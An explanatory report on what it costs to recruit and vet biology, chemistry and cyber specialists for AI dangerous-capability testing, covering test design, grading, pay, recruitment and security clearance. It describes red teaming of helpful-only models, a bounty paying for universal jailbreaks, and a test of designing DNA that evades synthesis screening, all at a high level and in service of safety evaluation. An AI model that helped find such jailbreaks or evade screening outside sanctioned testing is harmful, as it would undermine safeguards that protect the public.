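# What it costs to recruit experts for biological, chemical and cyber safety testing of AI

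## Why does testing for biological, chemical and cyber misuse need specialists?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological or chemical weapon or by breaking into computer systems. Many leading AI companies have committed to running such tests regularly. They publish the results in model reports or system cards, usually when they release the model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models.

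A developer normally sets a threshold first and then tests whether the model has reached it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemistry and biology. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of a known kind. It crosses the higher one if it can stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. The lower threshold depends on what beginners can't do alone, and the higher one on what experts know that hardly anyone else does. Testing a model against these thresholds therefore has to involve those beginners and experts, or at least somebody who knows what they know.

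### Four forms of test

The simplest form of test is a question set, or benchmark, which is a fixed list of questions or tasks that the model works through alone. The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the research groups SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, tests whether a model can give practical help with virology experiments that have gone wrong. Some of its questions include images. Question sets are fast, and a developer can repeat them on the next model. But they test the model without a user, which limits their usefulness when the concern is what users could do with its help.

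In red teaming, people try to get harmful help or behaviour out of a model by any route they can think of, which can reveal problems that no list of questions anticipated. However, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teamers stop once harmful content appears. Their tests therefore don't show whether a user could act on that content, or could have found as much with a web search.

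An expert baseline is the score specialists get on a test, or the time they take to complete it. Without one, a model's score means very little. For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, while the experts who took it averaged 0.221.

A human uplift trial is an experiment with people. One group does a task with the AI model, and another group, the control arm, does the same task without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio:

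U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people alone)

If the control group completes 20% of the steps and the group with the model completes 50%, U, the ratio of the two, is 2.5. If the control group completes none, the ratio is infinite, and they treat this as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have before. They also recommend testing the model alone on the task, because otherwise a trial can't distinguish people who used the model well from people who copied its answer.

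*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK institute uses it for the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no people involved. For misuse testing, the useful meaning is how much better people do with the model than the control arm does without it.

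Developers often combine these forms of testing. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported virology question sets, two uplift trials, expert red teaming and a further round of red teaming with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Building the test

Specialists, meaning people with professional or doctoral training in the field, describe a realistic route to harm, write the tasks and the marking guide, remove hazardous detail, supply the expert baseline, grade long answers, and judge what the result means for risk. In an undated job posting, *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, OpenAI gives one person a part in much of this work, from shaping scenarios and success criteria to leading the final review of biological risk in outsiders' submissions.

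Testers first have to identify the route to harm, because a test of the wrong step is no use to a developer. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model that Meta released for anyone to download. It describes how Meta, working with Frontier Design Group and other outside experts, had specialists identify the laboratory work that each phase of an attack would require, from obtaining an agent to producing and storing it. A layperson could guess at such a list, but would probably not know which steps defeat most people who try them, and those are the steps where help from a model would matter.

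Writing the test tasks also takes specialists. For one of Meta's tests, they wrote laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and added variants for other methods and conditions, producing 60 full-length protocols in all. The test has 400 multiple-choice questions, some of which ask the model to spot a missing step. Multiple-choice questions can be marked with an answer key, but long answers need a rubric that describes what earns marks, and a poor rubric makes the score unreliable. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard, therefore asks developers to explain how they created and checked their grading criteria.

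A realistic test of this sort can itself be an information hazard, meaning that it could help someone cause harm if it spread. Meta's team dealt with this before anyone wrote a protocol by picking 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones and building the test around them. Choosing a substitute takes as much knowledge as working on the original would, since the specialist must know which properties make the dangerous organism hard to handle and then find a low-risk one that shares them. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that results on a safe substitute do not always predict results on the real task, and they want researchers to show that a substitute predicts performance on similar tasks before anyone relies on it. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave any details that are still sensitive out of the public report, show them to an independent body, and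 include a statement from that body in the report.

The expert baseline requires specialists to take the test themselves. Meta reports that its model answered 32.7% of a set of 200 molecular biology questions correctly, about the same as the median score of 33% for biologists who answered the questions in their own areas. Without the biologists' scores, the model's result would look like a failing mark.

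Test conditions also affect how specialists compare with a model. Anthropic compares its models with 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, on a task of predicting and designing RNA sequences. The people were told to spend no more than two to three hours, while the models got two hours of tool use and a fixed allowance of text. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. If this is right, the comparison may understate what the model can do.

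### Marking the answers

The need for a trained grader is easiest to see in a harmless example. Some question sets introduce a fault into an ordinary laboratory protocol. In one, BioLP-Bench, the model must find the mistake that would make the experiment fail and ignore changes that make no difference.

Suppose a test question describes a failed experiment using PCR, the routine method for copying a stretch of DNA, and asks how to fix it. Taq, a standard PCR enzyme, copies roughly 1,000 letters of DNA a minute, so a stretch of 3,000 letters needs about three minutes in each cycle. The test writer has cut this step to 20 seconds, so the experiment produces nothing, and has also changed the brand of the plastic tubes, which does not matter. One answer is that the ingredients have degraded and the magnesium should be adjusted. Another is that the copying step is too short. Of the two fixes,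 only a longer copying step would work. But both answers are fluent, and bad ingredients and wrong magnesium levels do ruin PCR experiments, so a lay grader has no grounds for preferring either.

A marking guide helps up to a point. If it lists "copying step too short", a lay grader can mark that answer correct. But suppose the model's answer keeps the 20 seconds and replaces Taq with an engineered enzyme that copies many times faster. That could well work, but the guide doesn't mention it, so the lay grader marks it wrong. Multiple choice avoids this problem by ruling out unexpected answers, but that also makes the test less like real laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI rewrote ProtocolQA, another set of faulty protocols, from multiple choice into open questions to make it harder and more realistic. The change also makes the answers harder to grade.

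The people who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 found calculations that were off by a factor of ten or more and yield figures that were guesses. The model almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported a real paper's conclusions, which only a reader who knows the literature would notice. According to Anthropic, users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward.

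Computer intrusion is different because a program can often grade the test. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the attacker has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program checks whether the text is correct, so no person has to judge whether the reasoning was sound. Meta gave each model ten 15-minute attempts at every challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

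Specialists still have to build the cyber tests. Meta developed 12 private challenge templates, each based on a different way of taking over a program or getting past a defence. It also used ten practice machines from Hack The Box, a training site for penetration testers (people who break into systems with the owner's permission), and gave partial credit for intermediate steps. Someone who already knows how to break into the machine has to write down those steps. Some tests also require timing humans. Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from past competitions, rates each challenge's difficulty by how quickly human competitors solved it.

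Those human times are an imperfect guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models in Meta's comparison, solved none of the medium challenges but 12.5% of the hard ones. Meta also concedes that its exercises do not reproduce a company network with monitoring and defenders who respond. So even when a program marks every attempt, someone with experience of real intrusions has to judge how relevant a solved challenge is to a real attack.

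That last judgement seems the hardest to leave to a non-specialist. One of Anthropic's automated biology tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic intends to drop the test because its marking scheme can pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and exclude approaches that might. A person without training would have seen the score but not recognised these flaws.

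In the July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model less capable of developing new weapons than the older Claude Mythos 5, although Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on the automated tests. Part of the evidence was a harmless 24-hour exercise in protein design. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 required designs. Of two Opus 5 runs, one delivered 17 unranked designs and the other delivered nothing, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work.

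### Testers and subjects

In all of these jobs except the expert baseline, specialists work outside the experiment, as builders or judges. They can also take part as subjects. A developer recruits testers for their knowledge, and a few good ones may be enough. It recruits subjects because they resemble people in the threat scenario it is worried about, and it needs enough of them to compare groups reliably.

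Subjects in a test of Anthropic's lower threshold should resemble people with basic training. Many uplift trials therefore recruit novices, who have little or no training in the field. A virologist would do well with or without the model, so including one would obscure how much the model helps. Specialists in these trials work on the task and the grading instead. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic trial with this kind of split, in which the contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric.

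Testing against the higher threshold requires trained subjects, because it measures whether a model can replace rare expertise. In a test of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired five doctoral-level biologists with people skilled in using language models, and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but independent expert graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. Every team had the model, so the exercise compares specialists with generalists but cannot show what either group could have done without it.

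In other Mythos 5.1 tests, Anthropic gave people the open-ended work and used software for the rest. Experts in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning its help saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic's own STEM fellows, who are less specialised, tried similar exercises. Software ran the virology questions and sequence design tasks, on which the model often matched or beat strong human performers. Anthropic called the automated tests necessary but not sufficient. It found that the model stays below the higher threshold largely because people who worked with it reported weaknesses such as a lack of new ideas and poor strategic judgement.

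For Opus 5, by contrast, Anthropic ran no expert red teaming or uplift trials in this area, reasoning that the model did not push the frontier. The results still relied on earlier work by specialists. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science had helped develop the long virology tasks, and the comparison scores came from experts who had already taken the tests.

The LessWrong *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably stays below the higher threshold. It objects that so much of the finding depends on the subjective judgement of a group that may be fewer than ten experts, with just three for chemistry. The reviewers want Anthropic to recruit more experts. They also want new automated tests, because expert judgement may become too slow as models improve, though people with much the same training as the experts would have to write those tests.

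## What are specialists paid, and why are they hard to recruit?

Much of this work goes to part-time contractors, who find it on platforms that supply AI developers with graders, prompt writers and test subjects. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)*, listed around June 2026, is a typical example. The job is to write expert-level prompts, check a model's replies and classify conversations under set guidelines. Applicants must have a life-science doctorate or be studying for one, but they need no experience with AI. The work is remote and takes 15 to 25 hours a week. Mercor's *Chemistry Expert (PhD)* offers chemists the same terms, and OpenTrain's *Biology AI Safety Expert, PhD Required* (2026) is a nearly identical job on a rival platform.

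Some contracts involve more than reviewing. micro1's *Biosecurity & Synthetic Biology Expert* is for people with at least five years in the field, who would list biological misuse scenarios, design tests around them and rate the severity of each risk. FutureHouse's *Join our evals team!* recruits biologists to grade the organisation's AI research tools and take the same tests themselves to provide an expert baseline. 24-MAG's *PhD Chemistry AI Safety Consultant* is closer to the Mercor jobs. Handshake, a careers network that began supplying data to AI labs in 2025, advertises for an *AI Red Teamer, CBRNE* (2026) who can attack a model's safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats.

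In computer security, METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, pays engineers to complete tasks so that it can compare their times with a model's. Its *Contractor Software Engineers* dates from around January 2025. Lyptus Research's *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons* applies METR's method to offensive cyber tasks. Mercor's *Cybersecurity Expert* is for senior professionals who write test tasks about defending a company. Trajectory Labs wanted a full-time red teamer for two months to look for security risks in unreleased AI products.

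A few employers offer salaries instead. OpenAI advertised a post for a biosafety red teaming specialist. Spectrum Labs advertised two matching jobs, *GenAI Biosecurity Expert* (2026) and *GenAI Chemical Safety Expert* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sought a senior virologist in its posting *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*.

| Field | Work | Employer or platform | Advertised pay | Date |
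|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Safety prompts and review | Mercor | $65–70 an hour | About June 2026 |
| Biology | Safety prompts and review | OpenTrain | $65–70 an hour | 10 July 2026 |
| Biology | Misuse scenarios and severity ratings | micro1 | $50–90 an hour | Undated, online July 2026 |
| Biology | Grading and expert baselines | FutureHouse | About $50–100 an hour | Undated, online March 2026 |
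| Biology | Red teaming, salaried | Spectrum Labs | $150,000–178,000 a year | 13 August 2026 |
| Biology | Leading red teaming, salaried | OpenAI | $158,400–320,000 a year plus equity | Undated, online June 2026 |
| Biology | Virologist, salaried | UK AISI | £65,000–145,000 a year | Closed 6 September 2026 |
| Chemistry | Safety prompts and review | Mercor | $65–70 an hour | About June 2026 |
| Chemistry | Safety review | 24-MAG | $55–65 an hour | Undated, online June 2026 |
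| Chemistry | Red teaming, salaried | Spectrum Labs | $150,000–178,000 a year | 13 August 2026 |
| Several weapon types | Red teaming, full time | Handshake | $65–158 an hour | 29 May 2026 |
| Cyber and software | Human baselines | METR | $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour | About January 2025 |
| Cyber | Human baselines | Lyptus Research | Up to $100 an hour, or unpaid | Closed 15 March 2026 |
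| Cyber | Writing test tasks | Mercor | $80–90 an hour | Undated, online August 2026 |
| Cyber | AI red teaming | Trajectory Labs | $50–80 an hour | Closed 18 November 2025 |

All of these figures are offers, not average earnings. The METR and micro1 figures come from reposts on other job boards. The Trajectory Labs and Lyptus Research figures come from AI-generated summaries, so they are less reliable than the rest.

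Handshake reports that it pays about $60 million a month to more than 30,000 people, or roughly $2,000 each. At $65 an hour, that would be about 31 hours of work a month. The average covers everyone Handshake pays, most of whom may never work on weapons questions, but it suggests that the typical contractor does this work as a side job.

### Does safety work pay more?

In these listings, safety work doesn't clearly pay more than other AI work that needs the same degree. We would expect it to pay more if developers were bidding against each other for people with dangerous knowledge.

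The cleanest comparison of pay for safety and non-safety work comes from four biology jobs open on OpenTrain in July 2026. The safety job paid $65 to $70 an hour. Evaluating biology answers with no safety focus paid $70, a quality-assurance lead could earn up to $75, and refining biology prompts and model outputs paid $80 to $90. The safety job also had stricter requirements. Applicants had to live in the United States and have experience reviewing, grading or red-teaming technical content, while the best-paid job was open worldwide.

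Chemistry looks much the same. jobRxiv, a science jobs board, listed a chemistry safety job at $65 to $70 an hour alongside one for doctoral-level scientists at $55 to $80 and another in computational statistics at $70 to $100. In computer security, Mercor's *SWE (Cybersecurity)* puts the platform's general software engineering listings at $70 to $150 an hour. A security engineer could presumably take that work instead of red teaming at $50 to $80.

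One Mercor listing, *Virologist*, could support either answer. It was online in May 2026, was reposted by another job board, and offers biologists with doctorates $105 an hour to judge AI-generated biology and write marking guides. Most of the description reads like general labelling. But Mercor prefers people who know the literature in "biosecurity-adjacent areas", and accepts only US persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) who are in a country belonging to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If the job is ordinary labelling, Mercor pays its safety reviewers a third less than its other biologists, but if it is sensitive work described in general terms, the premium for such work is 50%.

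Handshake offers up to $158 an hour for a full-time job. Over a year of 2,080 hours (52 weeks of 40 hours), its range comes to about $135,000 to $329,000, which is close to OpenAI's salary range of $158,400 to $320,000. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so the top of Handshake's range is probably the going rate for a senior full-time specialist rather than a premium. Seniority doesn't reliably raise hourly offers, though. micro1 prefers its senior contributors to have eight to twenty years of experience but offers at most $90 an hour.

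The most likely explanation is that much contract safety work doesn't require rare knowledge. Any careful biologist can write hard prompts and apply a classification guide, and Mercor accepts doctoral students for this work. People who know how weapons programmes fail may well charge more, but developers often reach them through firms such as Deloitte or Frontier Design Group, whose fees don't appear in job listings.

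### From the hourly rate to the bill

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, give enough detail to turn METR's rate into a rough bill. They timed skilled people on software, machine learning and security tasks, including a set called HCAST, and used more than 800 attempts, or baselines, which took 2,529 hours altogether. At METR's base rate:

2,529 hours × $100 = $252,900

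METR's own staff made about 250 of the attempts, but these were on tasks of 30 seconds or less, so outside contractors worked nearly all the hours. METR raised its pay shortly before placing the advertisement, so some earlier hours may have cost less than $100.

Bonuses raise the cost further. METR pays everyone who completes a task an extra $50 for each hour that baseliners take on average, and pays the fastest a further $100 for each of those hours. If two people finish a task, one in three hours and the other in five, and a third gives up after four, base pay for the 12 hours comes to $1,200. The average finishing time is four hours, so the two finishers get $200 each and the faster one gets another $400. METR has spent $2,000 on two usable times, two-thirds more than base pay alone.

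Failed attempts also account for much of the cost. Only 286 of the 558 baselines on the longer tasks succeeded. An average attempt took about four and a half hours, or roughly $450 at the base rate, so each success cost about $880 once the failures are included. Kwa and colleagues attribute some of the failures to a lack of expertise and some to the pay scheme. Because the bonuses went to successes, a contractor who was stuck had good reason to guess quickly or give up, then try a task that looked more profitable.

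Recruiters first have to find out whether applicants are good enough. METR pays applicants to do a trial task that takes between 15 minutes and eight hours. Mercor offers up to $280 for a successful referral, equal to four hours of a biologist's pay at $70 an hour. Screening novices costs money too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which novices planned attacks and experts graded the plans. The team checked more than 2,000 registrants by hand. Assuming ten minutes each, that would be over 330 hours of work before anyone took part.

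Fraud slows the checking. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee, who needed people with very specific qualifications, had to recruit several times because scammers kept answering. METR recorded its baseliners' screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating, such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and reviewing those recordings takes time.

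Some paid time also goes to learning the job. When Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines, they found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Outsiders also lack context. On one real software problem from METR's own code, the person who maintained the code took five minutes and a contractor took 81, though both were skilled and both solutions got full marks. At $100 an hour, 81 minutes of work costs $135.

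The platform Mercor makes its money by adding a fee to the contractor's hourly rate, according to a third-party referral page for its *Cybersecurity Experts*. The page doesn't give the size of the fee, but with a hypothetical 30% fee, the client would pay $91 for a $70 hour.

Rejected work also costs money, and who bears that cost depends on the contract. An employer who pays by the hour pays for bad answers as well as good ones. A security listing on Hirenata, by contrast, offers $400 for each accepted task of about two to three hours. That is $133 to $200 an hour for someone whose work is always accepted, but half as much if the client rejects every second task. A high rate per task may therefore be little more than an hourly wage, with the worker bearing the risk of rejection.

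Management is probably the largest cost that hourly rates leave out. An essay from METR about a laboratory trial with 153 novices says four people worked on the trial for over a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit the participants. The author thinks a shortage of talent, especially people who can run such operations well, holds back further trials more than a lack of money does.

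Employers also pay costs beyond salary. The £145,000 paid at UK AISI's top level consists of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 technical allowance. The institute adds a pension contribution of 28.97% of the base salary, or about £21,600. A year of that virologist's work would therefore cost at least £166,600, before any payroll tax, office or laboratory costs.

### Who can take the work

The number of people with the right doctorate is a poor guide to how many a developer can hire. UK AISI wanted candidates with deep knowledge of viruses or other microbes, experience of judging how new technology could be misused, and the ability to design tests whose answers nobody knows in advance. The virologist also had to live in the UK, work from the London office at least three days a week and qualify for a security clearance. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 people have the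 scientific training. If half of them meet the residence rules, a fifth of those have worked on misuse, and a tenth of those would change jobs, only ten candidates are left.

Those ten already have jobs. UK AISI has to compete for specialists with the employers on its list of useful backgrounds, which includes the defence ministry and its laboratory, public health agencies, universities, biotechnology companies and AI developers. OpenAI's upper limit is $320,000 before equity, compared with UK AISI's £145,000, or about $190,000 at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. The technical allowance almost doubles the base salary at the top level, which narrows the gap considerably. UK AISI also advertises direct influence on government and early access to new models, which may matter more to some virologists than the difference in pay.

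Some American contract jobs exclude candidates by location or visa status. Mercor's biology and chemistry safety jobs are for people in the United States, and the company cannot take candidates who rely on an H-1B visa, for skilled foreign workers, or on STEM OPT, which lets foreign science and engineering graduates work temporarily after their degrees. That excludes many young researchers at American universities who might otherwise take the work at $70 an hour. Spectrum Labs also excludes residents of Illinois and Texas.

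Some restrictions come from the specialist's main employer. Mercor tells applicants that the work will not involve confidential information from any employer, client or institution. This protects everyone legally, but a vaccine developer's most useful knowledge about why a process fails may be what their employer regards as confidential. A testing contract can also forbid a specialist from working for competing AI companies, which makes a biologist who has tested one company's model unavailable to the others, at least for a while.

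Some of the expertise needed may not be available to hire at all. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) argues that assessing biological risk probably takes experience of countering biological weapons, as well as an understanding of what different pathogens can do. It adds that only a few people in government may have this expertise, which makes it hard to recruit. The paper doesn't count these people, and it is three years old. Those who leave government with the right experience may also be unable to discuss the most relevant parts of it.

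Gupta and colleagues report no such trouble. They found 67 experts, including 12 technical experts in biology and 12 in chemistry, partly because of how they defined an expert. A scientist who had finished a relevant doctorate, or was well advanced in one, could qualify without having worked on weapons. That may be enough to mark a beginner's plan, but it probably isn't enough to judge whether a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists in Anthropic's higher threshold. How scarce suitable biologists are therefore depends heavily on which test the developer wants to run.

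Chemistry has the same split. Mercor has closed its chemistry safety listing and now sends applicants to a standing pool of chemists, from which it draws when a client starts a project at short notice. A company wouldn't need a worldwide search to find that sort of chemist. AiDOOS's *Chemical Security Specialist* role requires a doctorate focused on explosives or chemical weapons and five to eight or more years of work in defending against them. The first kind of chemist can say whether a reaction would work, but may not know what stops people from turning the product into a weapon. When the outside reviewers of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 testing complained that it had relied on just three chemistry experts, they were asking for more of the second kind, who are hard to find.

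Cyber specialists are easier to find. Banks, software companies and security firms employ them, and offensive skills are useful in ordinary, lawful jobs. A July 2026 repost of Mercor's *Cybersecurity Experts* listing, at $70 to $90 an hour, included the note "309 hired this month", although it isn't clear whether that figure covers only this job. The work can also be split into small pieces. Lyptus Research asked for a minimum of only six to 12 hours and offered an unpaid option, which suggests it expected some people to join out of interest.

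Cyber skill is also easier to check than biology skill. METR doesn't insist on credentials, because it can set a task and see whether the applicant solves it. Checking costs little when a program can mark the answer. A biology recruiter who set a hard troubleshooting question would need another biologist to mark it, so recruiters have to rely on degrees and years of experience instead. The harder part of recruiting in cyber is that good people have other offers, including general software work for AI companies at up to $150 an hour.

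Willingness also limits recruitment. Handshake warns applicants that they will regularly write and judge scenarios about weapons of mass destruction, and wants people who can keep such thinking separate from their personal values. OpenAI looks for someone "resilient and thoughtful" with sensitive material. These statements suggest that employers expect some qualified people to be uncomfortable with the work. A biologist who has spent a career containing pathogens may not want to spend evenings describing how to spread one, even for a good cause, and may worry about what happens to the text afterwards. It is unclear how many people turn the work down for this reason.

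Response rates give some sense of the effort recruitment takes. For the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), organisers invited 182 AI researchers and 25 agreed, or 14%. Ten of the 25 came through professional connections or other participants' recommendations. In Amazon's trial, organisers invited over 7,000 potential novices. More than 2,000 registered and 527 became usable participants, under 8% of those invited. Gupta and colleagues give no comparable count for the experts, saying only that they were recruited through a similar network of contacts. The 14% therefore comes from a neighbouring field, and from people who only had to talk about their own subject. Weapons testing asks for more and offers less to publish, so its response rate could be lower.

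Researchers surveyed by Bo and colleagues rated lack of participants a smaller barrier to studies with people than lack of time or funding. On a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 is highly impactful, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Few of those studies would have needed a weapons specialist, though. The interviewees who worked on health described trouble reaching medical specialists, while crowd workers and undergraduates were easier to recruit.

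### Specialists as trial subjects

Testing the higher threshold means recruiting specialists as subjects, which is harder than hiring them to write or mark the tests. The METR essay says that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, but it gives no numbers. Several reasons follow from how a trial works.

A trial needs far more people than a panel of testers does. To recruit 40 virologists at the 14% response rate above, a developer would have to invite about 290 who are qualified, available and eligible. It might need to invite even more, because that rate was for interviews and a trial takes a week. If the scenario concerns one family of viruses, there may not be 290 suitable people to invite.

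The work is also less convenient than Mercor's, whose contractors choose their own hours and work from home. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that subjects in laboratory trials need direct observation, for their safety and for the data, so they have to attend in person. It assumes that most such trials will use college students, who tend to be motivated and already know something about AI. In the METR essay's trial, novices did laboratory tasks over eight weeks. A senior virologist with a laboratory to run can't commit that much time, though a student might over a summer.

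Half of the specialists would also go into the control arm and work without AI, though they may have agreed to take part because they were curious about the model. Some will already be used to working with AI, so they give up more than a novice with no settled way of working. The organisers must persuade them to stop using it for the study and then check that they have.

Recruitment is harder when experts work in teams. In an exercise with pairs, such as Anthropic's on crop defence, the organisers lose the whole pair if one member drops out. They must also match teams on experience, since one brilliant plant pathologist in the wrong group could skew the results. The wages for such an exercise are modest. Five biologists working for 16 hours each, at Handshake's ceiling of $158 an hour, would cost $12,640. It is harder to find five suitable people who can all work on the same two days.

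Finally, an expert can't fill every role in a trial. Anyone who wrote the tasks already knows the answers and can't be a subject, and nobody should mark their own plan. In the biology part of Amazon's trial, 139 novices produced 184 plans, because some wrote a second version with the model's help. At least two technical experts scored each plan, making at least 368 reviews, or about 31 for each of the 12 biologists. A trial that used biologists as subjects would need another group to mark the plans, and the markers would have to know at least as much as the subjects.

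### Growing demand

Employers expect to need more of these people. UK AISI said in its 2026 virologist advertisement that its chemical and biological team would "hugely scale" its evaluations over the following twelve months. Handshake expects spending on AI training data to grow three to five times in the next few years, which would draw on many of the same doctoral-level contractors for work unrelated to safety. OpenAI's specialist has to manage a bounty programme for outside researchers who find biological risks and keep it supplied with qualified people.

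More frequent trials would add to this. The METR essay proposes perhaps two in-depth trials a year, rising over time, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. That is too little time to start looking for virologists, so a developer needs people who have already passed the checks and can start at once. This makes a standing pool like Mercor's valuable even when it isn't being used. UK AISI similarly keeps an expression of interest open for scientists who don't fit any current vacancy.

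Outside scrutiny of AI models adds to the demand for specialists and also splits them between developers and independent testers. In 2023, after 15 leading AI companies had signed White House commitments that called for external red teaming, Anderljung and colleagues argued that independent testers need pay high enough to attract top experts, and that a leading model should undergo at least six months of outside scrutiny or red teaming before release. They also warned that a developer who chooses and pays its own testers can put pressure on them. If that warning is taken seriously, a specialist on a developer's payroll can't also serve as its independent examiner. Where only a handful of people know a subject well enough, each one a developer hires makes an outside team harder to put together.

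## What vetting do testers need, and what does it add?

Even a qualified, willing specialist has to be trusted with the test material, because the questions may be an information hazard and a good answer from the model could be more dangerous than the questions.

Testers also often get a version of the model that the public can't use. Safeguards make a model refuse dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model can do. Most of the people who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 therefore used an early "helpful-only" version, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards against harmful requests. The finished Mythos 5.1 has safeguards, though looser ones than its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, and Anthropic provides even this version only to people and organisations it has vetted.

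The model is also usually unreleased. Anderljung and colleagues worry that wider access makes it easier for someone to leak or steal a model, which can't be undone. One approach they suggest is "structured access", in which the model stays on the developer's servers and testers send it questions over the internet. This protects the model, but testers can still copy its answers. Nuclear weapons pose a further problem because much of the knowledge a tester needs is classified, and the government, not the developer, decides who may see it.

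A test that avoids dangerous material, like the one Meta built around low-risk organisms, needs less vetting but may also be less informative about the risk. SecureBio wrote "creative biology" questions about the unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603, while biologists with doctorates scored 14% on a subset. Anthropic treats the result as a weak signal and couldn't say what score should count as worrying, because nobody knows how the questions relate to weapons work.

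### Credentials and confidentiality

The lightest vetting confirms applicants' identity and claimed training. Recruiters need this check anyway to keep out scammers, but it is weak evidence of whether someone can keep a secret. Employees may face more vetting. For example, OpenAI runs background checks on applicants for its biosafety red teaming post, although it will consider qualified people with arrest or conviction records, as local fair-chance laws require.

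The next level is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal what the tester learns. OpenAI's biology bug bounty combines an NDA with a light check on applicants. It pays outsiders to find a "universal jailbreak", one prompt that gets a model past its safeguards on every question in a fixed set. The 2025 rounds used ten questions about biology and chemistry, and the GPT-5.5 round in 2026 used five about biology. In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

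Applicants need a ChatGPT account and submit a short form giving their name, affiliation and experience. The announcement lists no doctorate or nationality requirement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the company also invites people from a vetted list of trusted biology red teamers. The person in the biosafety post reviews applications and can invite other known experts. Everyone who is accepted signs an NDA, which in the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, model replies, findings and communications.

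This is modest vetting for a test with dangerous questions, but participants attack a model whose safeguards are switched on, so most of their attempts should fail. Someone who succeeds has both a working jailbreak and the answers it produced. An NDA lets OpenAI sue that person after a leak, but it can't make the information secret again. The NDA probably deters a university biologist with a career to protect more than someone with little to lose.

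Light vetting is quick. In the first biology bounty, OpenAI (2025) opened applications on 17 July and started testing 12 days later, on 29 July. For the GPT-5 round, OpenAI (2025) opened applications on 25 August and started testing 22 days later, on 16 September. OpenAI cut the wait to five days for the GPT-5.5 round. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* says testing started on 28 April and applications stayed open until 22 June, so OpenAI could vet late applicants while others tested. People who applied for that round don't have to reapply for the permanent programme, so they avoid the wait when the next model arrives.

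### Government clearance

Security clearance is much slower. In Britain, a Security Check (SC) allows regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV) to top secret material. DV includes a long interview and a closer look at the person's finances and private life. The main American levels are Secret, for information whose release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret, for information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage.

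American clearances go almost entirely to US citizens. A green card is enough for some of Mercor's restricted jobs, but not normally for a clearance. British rules depend more on how long someone has lived in the country. SC usually requires about five years of residence. DV usually requires around ten, according to a reposted AI Security Institute advertisement for its chemical and biological team.

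UK AISI makes appointments to that team conditional on DV, but it will sponsor candidates who don't already have it. Some posts have been more restrictive. An older advertisement, from when the organisation was called the AI Safety Institute, required DV and UK nationality for a post leading research on specialised biology and chemistry models.

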